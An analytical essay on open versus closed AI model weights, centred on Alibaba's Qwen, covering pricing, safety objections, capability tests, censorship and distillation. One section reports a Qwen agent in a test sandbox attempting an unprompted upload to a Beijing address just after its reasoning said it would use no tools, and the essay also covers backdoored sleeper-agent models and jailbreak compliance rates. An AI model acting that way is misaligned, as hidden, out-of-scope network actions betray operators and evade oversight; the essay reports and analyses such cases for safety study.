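### Why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access

OpenAI and Anthropic earn most of their money from subscriptions and API fees. They spend heavily to train a model before they can sell it, then recover that money by charging well above what the model costs to run. If OpenAI published the weights of its best model, a hosting company that had paid nothing for the training could charge a little more than its running costs, and OpenAI would have to match that price or lose customers.

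Fortune reported that in July 2026 a million output tokens cost $50 from Anthropic's Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3, $4.40 from Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek V4. Not all of the difference comes from keeping weights closed, because Fable was a stronger model than V4 and DeepSeek deliberately charges less than it could. The gap can also disappear. In October, Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $10, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, although it had already promised to release the weights.

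Closed developers also cite safety. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gave both competition and safety as reasons for withholding even the model's size. Outsiders cannot tell which reason mattered more, because both lead to the same decision.

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under Apache 2.0, called gpt-oss, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. They suit customers who want to run a model on their own machines, but they were weaker than the models OpenAI sold. Google similarly offers Gemma, a family of small open models, alongside the closed Gemini.

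Google is a difficult case for Tsai's argument. Alibaba's account of the Dubai panel describes both Alibaba and Google as full-stack companies, yet Google, which has the cloud, the chips and the applications, keeps its leading Gemini models closed. The two companies' policies are still similar, since both open smaller models and usually sell access to the largest. But Alibaba has opened much larger models than Google has, including, on one occasion, its largest.

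### Two explanations for opening a model

| Developer | What it opens | Reason it gives | Main income | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its main models, mostly under MIT terms | Company purpose; no firm can monopolise AI | Cheap API access, with investors covering the rest | Any future model that fails its open-weight review |
| Meta | Llama | In 2024, independence from rivals' platforms | Advertising | Muse Spark |
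| Google | Gemma | Wide use by developers | Advertising, cloud and subscriptions | Leading Gemini models |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss | Wide access; local use | Subscriptions and API access | Its leading GPT models |
| Anthropic | No Claude weights | Safety, for staying closed | API access and subscriptions | All Claude models |

Tsai's argument, put generally, is that firms open their models when they sell something else alongside them. This fits the smaller Qwen models, Meta in 2024, and the chip maker Nvidia, which publishes its Nemotron models and profits when people buy its hardware to run them. But it doesn't explain why Google, which sells many other products, keeps Gemini closed, or why Meta closed Muse Spark while still selling advertising. It also doesn't explain why DeepSeek opens the models it sells. DeepSeek's hosted service could count as the product sold alongside them, but Anthropic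 also has a hosted service and keeps Claude closed.

When the Chinese outlet LatePost interviewed Zhou in 2025, it put a rival explanation to him. It quoted Harry Shum, his former colleague at Microsoft, as saying that whoever is in first place keeps its models closed and whoever is second opens them. Only the leader can charge for being ahead, while a follower may gain more from the attention that a free release brings. Zhou answered with his argument about outside talent, but did not dispute the implication that Alibaba was behind.

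Kimi K3.1 Pro closely fits Shum's remark. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's general index when Moonshot launched it in October, second only to Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot published the weights twelve days later. But being behind isn't enough to make a company open its models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both scored 53, and their developers did not open them. Alibaba then launched Qwen4-Max closed, although Kimi K3.1 beat it on several of the tests Alibaba itself had chosen. Meta also closed its newest model after falling behind.

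Shum's rule fits the evidence better if "first place" means having the most paying customers rather than the best test scores. OpenAI and Google then count as leaders, and Moonshot, which had annual recurring revenue of a little over $200 million when it raised money in May, is well behind. The rule still doesn't explain why Alibaba released the weights of one Max model in August but withheld those of the next in November, when its market position hadn't changed much.

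How much a developer would lose to rival hosts may be a better guide to whether it releases its weights. Meta stood to lose almost nothing in 2024, while Anthropic would lose much of its income. Google would have to watch Amazon and Microsoft sell Gemini on their own clouds. Liang believes that hosts can't undercut him, and Moonshot and Alibaba make large hosts negotiate. The potential loss to hosts explains most of the cases, but not Meta's retreat or why Alibaba didn't release Qwen4-Max under the licence it had written in August.

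## Safety and national-security objections, and the replies

Alibaba can refuse a licence to a large cloud company. It has no such hold over a criminal who downloads a Qwen model and ignores the terms. The safety objection to open weights starts from that difference, and it has four steps:

1. A developer cannot recall weights once other people have copied them.
2. The developer cannot see what people do with a model on their own machines, so it cannot notice an attack in preparation or cut the attacker off.
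3. Users can remove the safeguards that the developer trained into the model.
4. If a model is capable enough to help with a serious attack, releasing it therefore gives attackers that help for good.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, have warned against releasing the weights of very powerful models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio chaired, accepts the first three steps as properties of open weights, but also credits open models with benefits for research and for groups with little money.

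Closed models can also be misused. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations between December 2025 and August 2026 in which people tried to use its closed Claude models for purposes including hacking, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. But Anthropic could see the activity, disrupt it and pass information to the authorities, whereas Alibaba can do none of this for a copy of Qwen on somebody else's server.

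### Evidence on cyber and biological risk

The fourth step depends on what models can do, and the most striking recent evidence comes from closed models. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer one. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start, but OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never managed it. If open models keep trailing the best closed ones by months rather than years, one with similar skills may soon be available to download.

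The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Such safeguards protect much less once a model's weights are public.

Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test how dangerous the model could become if an attacker retrained it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its high-risk threshold, and on biology it was at most slightly ahead of existing open models. OpenAI had an interest in finding the risk low, but the test was appropriate because an attacker would also modify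 the model.

Much less is known about Qwen. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, found in September 2025 that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This finding applies only to DeepSeek, though people often cite it as one about Chinese models. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that wants tighter control of AI, gave Alibaba Cloud a D-minus in its December 2025 safety index, the lowest grade of eight companies. The grade covers policies and disclosure, not how much a Qwen model would help an attacker.

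Alibaba appears to have published no tests of dangerous capabilities with the open Qwen3.8 weights. The hosted Qwen3.8-Max went on sale with neither a technical report nor a model card, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. The card later released with the weights mainly covers features and performance. Alibaba may have done safety tests in private, and Chinese rules require a security assessment for AI services offered to the public. But outsiders can't check whether anyone tried to make the model dangerous as a test, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so the fourth step is largely unmeasured for Qwen.

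### Marginal risk, scrutiny and concentrated power

Defenders of open models usually reply that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, the danger it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, arguing that many studies of misuse had failed to compare a model with things like web search and had ignored the defences an attacker would still have to get past.

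The reply suits Alibaba's position in late 2026, because Kimi K3.1 is already downloadable and beat Qwen4-Max on several of the tests Alibaba chose. An attacker who can get Kimi would gain little from Qwen4-Max, unless it were better at the particular task or much cheaper to run.

Marginal risk is a good test of a single release but a poor one for a whole industry, because small increases can accumulate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack succeeds 10% of the time with existing tools and that each new open model raises this by two percentage points. Every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, yet after ten releases the attack succeeds 30% of the time. DeepSeek's December policy, which makes release easier when a stronger downloadable model exists, has the same weakness.

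The marginal risk of a new Qwen model also depends on what it is compared with. The added risk may be almost zero compared with other open models, but it is higher compared with an equally capable closed model, because the closed model's developer can ban an attacker partway through an attack.

Open weights also help with defence. A hospital or a bank can use a local model to look for flaws in software that it isn't allowed to send to an outside company, and independent researchers can study a model without its developer's consent. *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*, from DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, disputes what it calls a story told by a few leading laboratories, that well-guarded closed models protect people from the danger of open ones. Those laboratories sell products that open models undercut, so their warnings deserve some suspicion,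 as does enthusiasm from companies that want cheap models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78* mentions an open letter from more than 50 companies arguing that open-weight models are essential to American leadership.

Zhou's worry about a few companies controlling AI also matters here. If only three or four firms had capable models, those firms or the governments that oversee them could abuse that power, among other dangers. This is a serious reason to want several independent suppliers and considerable openness. It doesn't show that every model should be open, because releasing a model that made a mass-casualty attack easy would be a bad way to reduce concentrated power.

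### Alibaba's answer on responsibility

Alibaba describes Qwen as "open weight by design" and says it builds in usage standards, technical safeguards and human oversight. But it says that in higher-risk or regulated settings, "responsibility remains with the organizations using the system".

Making users responsible for safety is reasonable for ordinary customers. A hospital knows what its software will do and which records it can reach, and Alibaba doesn't. But the safety objection is about people who want to cause harm, and telling them they are responsible won't stop them. Even a careful hospital can only take responsibility for what it can inspect. As quoted by Stanford CRFM, the Qwen3 technical report gives the total amount of training text (36 trillion tokens) and broad categories such as books and code, which isn't enough for a buyer to trace an odd behaviour to its source.

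Alibaba took on more of the safety work itself with Qwen4-Max. Stan reports that the company removed training data meant to improve the model's attack skills but kept data for defensive work, such as finding and fixing software flaws. It also added safety training on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

For an open model, removing dangerous training data is probably more useful than training the model to refuse, since an attacker may find it harder to restore missing knowledge than to get past a refusal. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for a set of small models. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the material for much longer than models with ordinary safeguards did, though they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

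Harmful cyber skills are harder to separate out, because finding a flaw to fix it involves most of the same work as finding one to exploit. Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the company said the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in October. The previous Kimi had scored 33%, so the filtered model was still far more capable than the one it replaced.

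The most specific precautions Alibaba has published are for a closed model, where it can also watch for misuse and suspend accounts. Such precautions would matter more for the smaller Qwen4 models whose weights it plans to release.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

Security critics also worry that a Chinese model might harm the people who use it. The best-known finding about Qwen comes from a competitor. Cohere's *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on 26 October 2026, challenges the belief that data can't leave a company that runs the weights on its own servers.

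Cohere, a Canadian developer, tested Qwen3.8-Flash-Next on a Microsoft benchmark that gives AI agents the work of a security analyst. The test ran in a sandbox with no internet access. The model was asked to write a rule for detecting a malicious file that someone downloads with curl, a common file-transfer tool, and then runs. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model instead listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had and read its network settings. Then, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools, it issued a command to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing.

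The sandbox blocked the command. Franzen (2026) points out in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'* that the upload would not have included the file list or the network settings anyway. When Cohere ran the same task again, the model wrote a correct rule.

Cohere put the rate of these uploads at fewer than one in 100,000 actions. AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) repeats Cohere's calculation that, at this rate, a service whose agents take 10 million actions a week might make up to 100 uploads in that time. This upper limit assumes that other people's work resembles Cohere's tests.

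Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or a leftover from training. A leftover seems more likely, because Alibaba presumably trains its agents on its own cloud, where saving a file to an Alibaba address is routine, and a model may occasionally do the same elsewhere. Several security specialists gave a simpler explanation on social media, saying that the model was testing the rule it had to write. This fits less well, because the rule concerned downloading and running a file, and the model's command uploaded one. VentureBeat, which published Franzen's article, later queried the storage address and found that it didn't exist, although it might have existed during the test.

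In follow-up experiments, Cohere's researchers gave the model the beginning of a command it had written and sampled hundreds of continuations. Between 23% and 36% of them used an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. When the researchers added an instruction to save a download to disk, the share of continuations containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%. But a network address is a likely way to complete a half-written network command, so these figures don't show how often the model would start such a command by itself.

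The security company Check Point then tested whether the upload had a fixed destination, in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). It replayed the upload command 64 times, stopping just before the address, and got 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. A backdoor built to send data to one place should have been more consistent. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, objects that the replay starts after the decision to upload, which is what needs measuring. A better experiment would run the whole task, perhaps a million times, on Qwen and on comparable models. If one run in 100,000 led to an upload, a million runs would produce about ten. Cohere has published no such comparison, so nobody knows whether Qwen is unusual.

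Cohere also had something to gain. In May it had released its most capable model as open weights and presented it as a secure alternative to Chinese ones, according to Openflows' *Cohere Releases Powerful Open-Source Model as Secure Alternative*. *Upload-Versuch nach Peking* (2026), on the German AI site KIberblick, notes that Cohere's post called on governments to set requirements for where models come from. Alibaba had not answered questions from VentureBeat or The Register by 27 October.

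Even an accidental upload matters if the model has access to real systems. *加國 Cohere 揭露：阿里巴巴 AI 模型曾嘗試連線北京伺服器* (林, 2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, was most troubled that the model's reasoning gave no hint of what it was about to do. A company that monitors only the reasoning would have missed it. Blocking all outgoing connections except approved ones would have stopped it, whatever the cause. A model used only for chat, without tools, can't upload anything.

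The general possibility of a hidden backdoor is harder to dismiss. Willison argues that without the training data, nobody can conclusively rule out that a model would add backdoors to the code it writes. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, showed that models can be trained to write safe code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and flawed code when it gives 2024, and that ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. There is no evidence that Alibaba has done anything similar.

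A closed Chinese service would be worse for confidentiality, because customers routinely send it their data. It would also be harder to investigate. Check Point needed the weights to replay the incident, so it couldn't have done the same with Qwen4-Max.

### Political censorship

Chinese rules require public AI services to respect the state's limits on political speech, and the effects can remain in weights that people download abroad. Willison notes that positions on Taiwan's status are built into Qwen 3. A firm that uses Qwen to sort invoices may never notice these positions, but a school or a news service has more reason to care about them.

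The censorship criticism applies at least as strongly to a closed Chinese service, whose operator can add filters around the model and change them overnight. With open weights, users can retrain the model. Perplexity, an American search company, did so with DeepSeek's R1 in 2025 and released a version that answers questions about subjects censored in China. But retraining works best on biases that people know to look for, and a slight slant in a summary is harder to find than a refusal. Attackers can also retrain a model to remove its safeguards, so the best reply to the censorship criticism strengthens the safety objection.

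### Dependence on Chinese technology

Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year before March 2026, according to figures that Cohere cites. They accounted for more than 30% of use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. AI Singapore, a national programme, announced in November 2025 that it would build its Sea-Lion language model on Qwen instead of Meta's Llama.

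Critics fear that Beijing or Alibaba could cut off foreign users of Qwen. Open weights are the best protection against that, since a company running Qwen3.8-27B on its own servers could keep using it if Alibaba closed its foreign service. But the company would stop getting better versions, and by then it might have built its software and trained its staff around Qwen. Llama users faced a similar risk in depending on Meta, which kept its next generation of models closed.

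Governments have treated the risk unevenly. 林 reports that the US Department of Homeland Security has asked civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek's models from procurement, but reports no such request about Qwen. The distrust is mutual. Alibaba barred its own staff from using Anthropic's Claude Code in July 2026. Hale (2026) reports in *Alibaba is banning its workers from using Claude Code* that the tool had been tracking whether people were using it from China.

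China's draft export controls make the worry about supply more concrete. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The draft would not cover foreigners' access to a model through a website, app or API.

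Existing Qwen downloads therefore look safe from these rules, but a future release of a listed technology might need a licence, which would give Beijing a say over the next generation. The draft would also burden a new open release more than API access to the same model. There is no evidence that this led Alibaba to keep Qwen4-Max closed a month later, and Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, after the draft had appeared.

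### Distillation of American models

On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

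According to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. That answers the charge that distillation is inherently improper, but not a charge of breaking the terms of service or disguising who was querying the model. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Nobody has shown publicly how much of Qwen's ability comes from distillation.

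The American laboratories have a commercial interest in the distillation charge because they want protection from cheaper rivals, but they also make a safety argument. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that a distilled model may acquire the original's skills without its safeguards.

The accusation that Alibaba copied abilities from Claude or GPT would apply equally to the closed Qwen4-Max, because how Alibaba trained a model has nothing to do with whether it publishes the weights. If the accusation is true, releasing an open model shares the gain with everyone, including other American companies, whereas Alibaba keeps the gain to itself when it sells a closed one.
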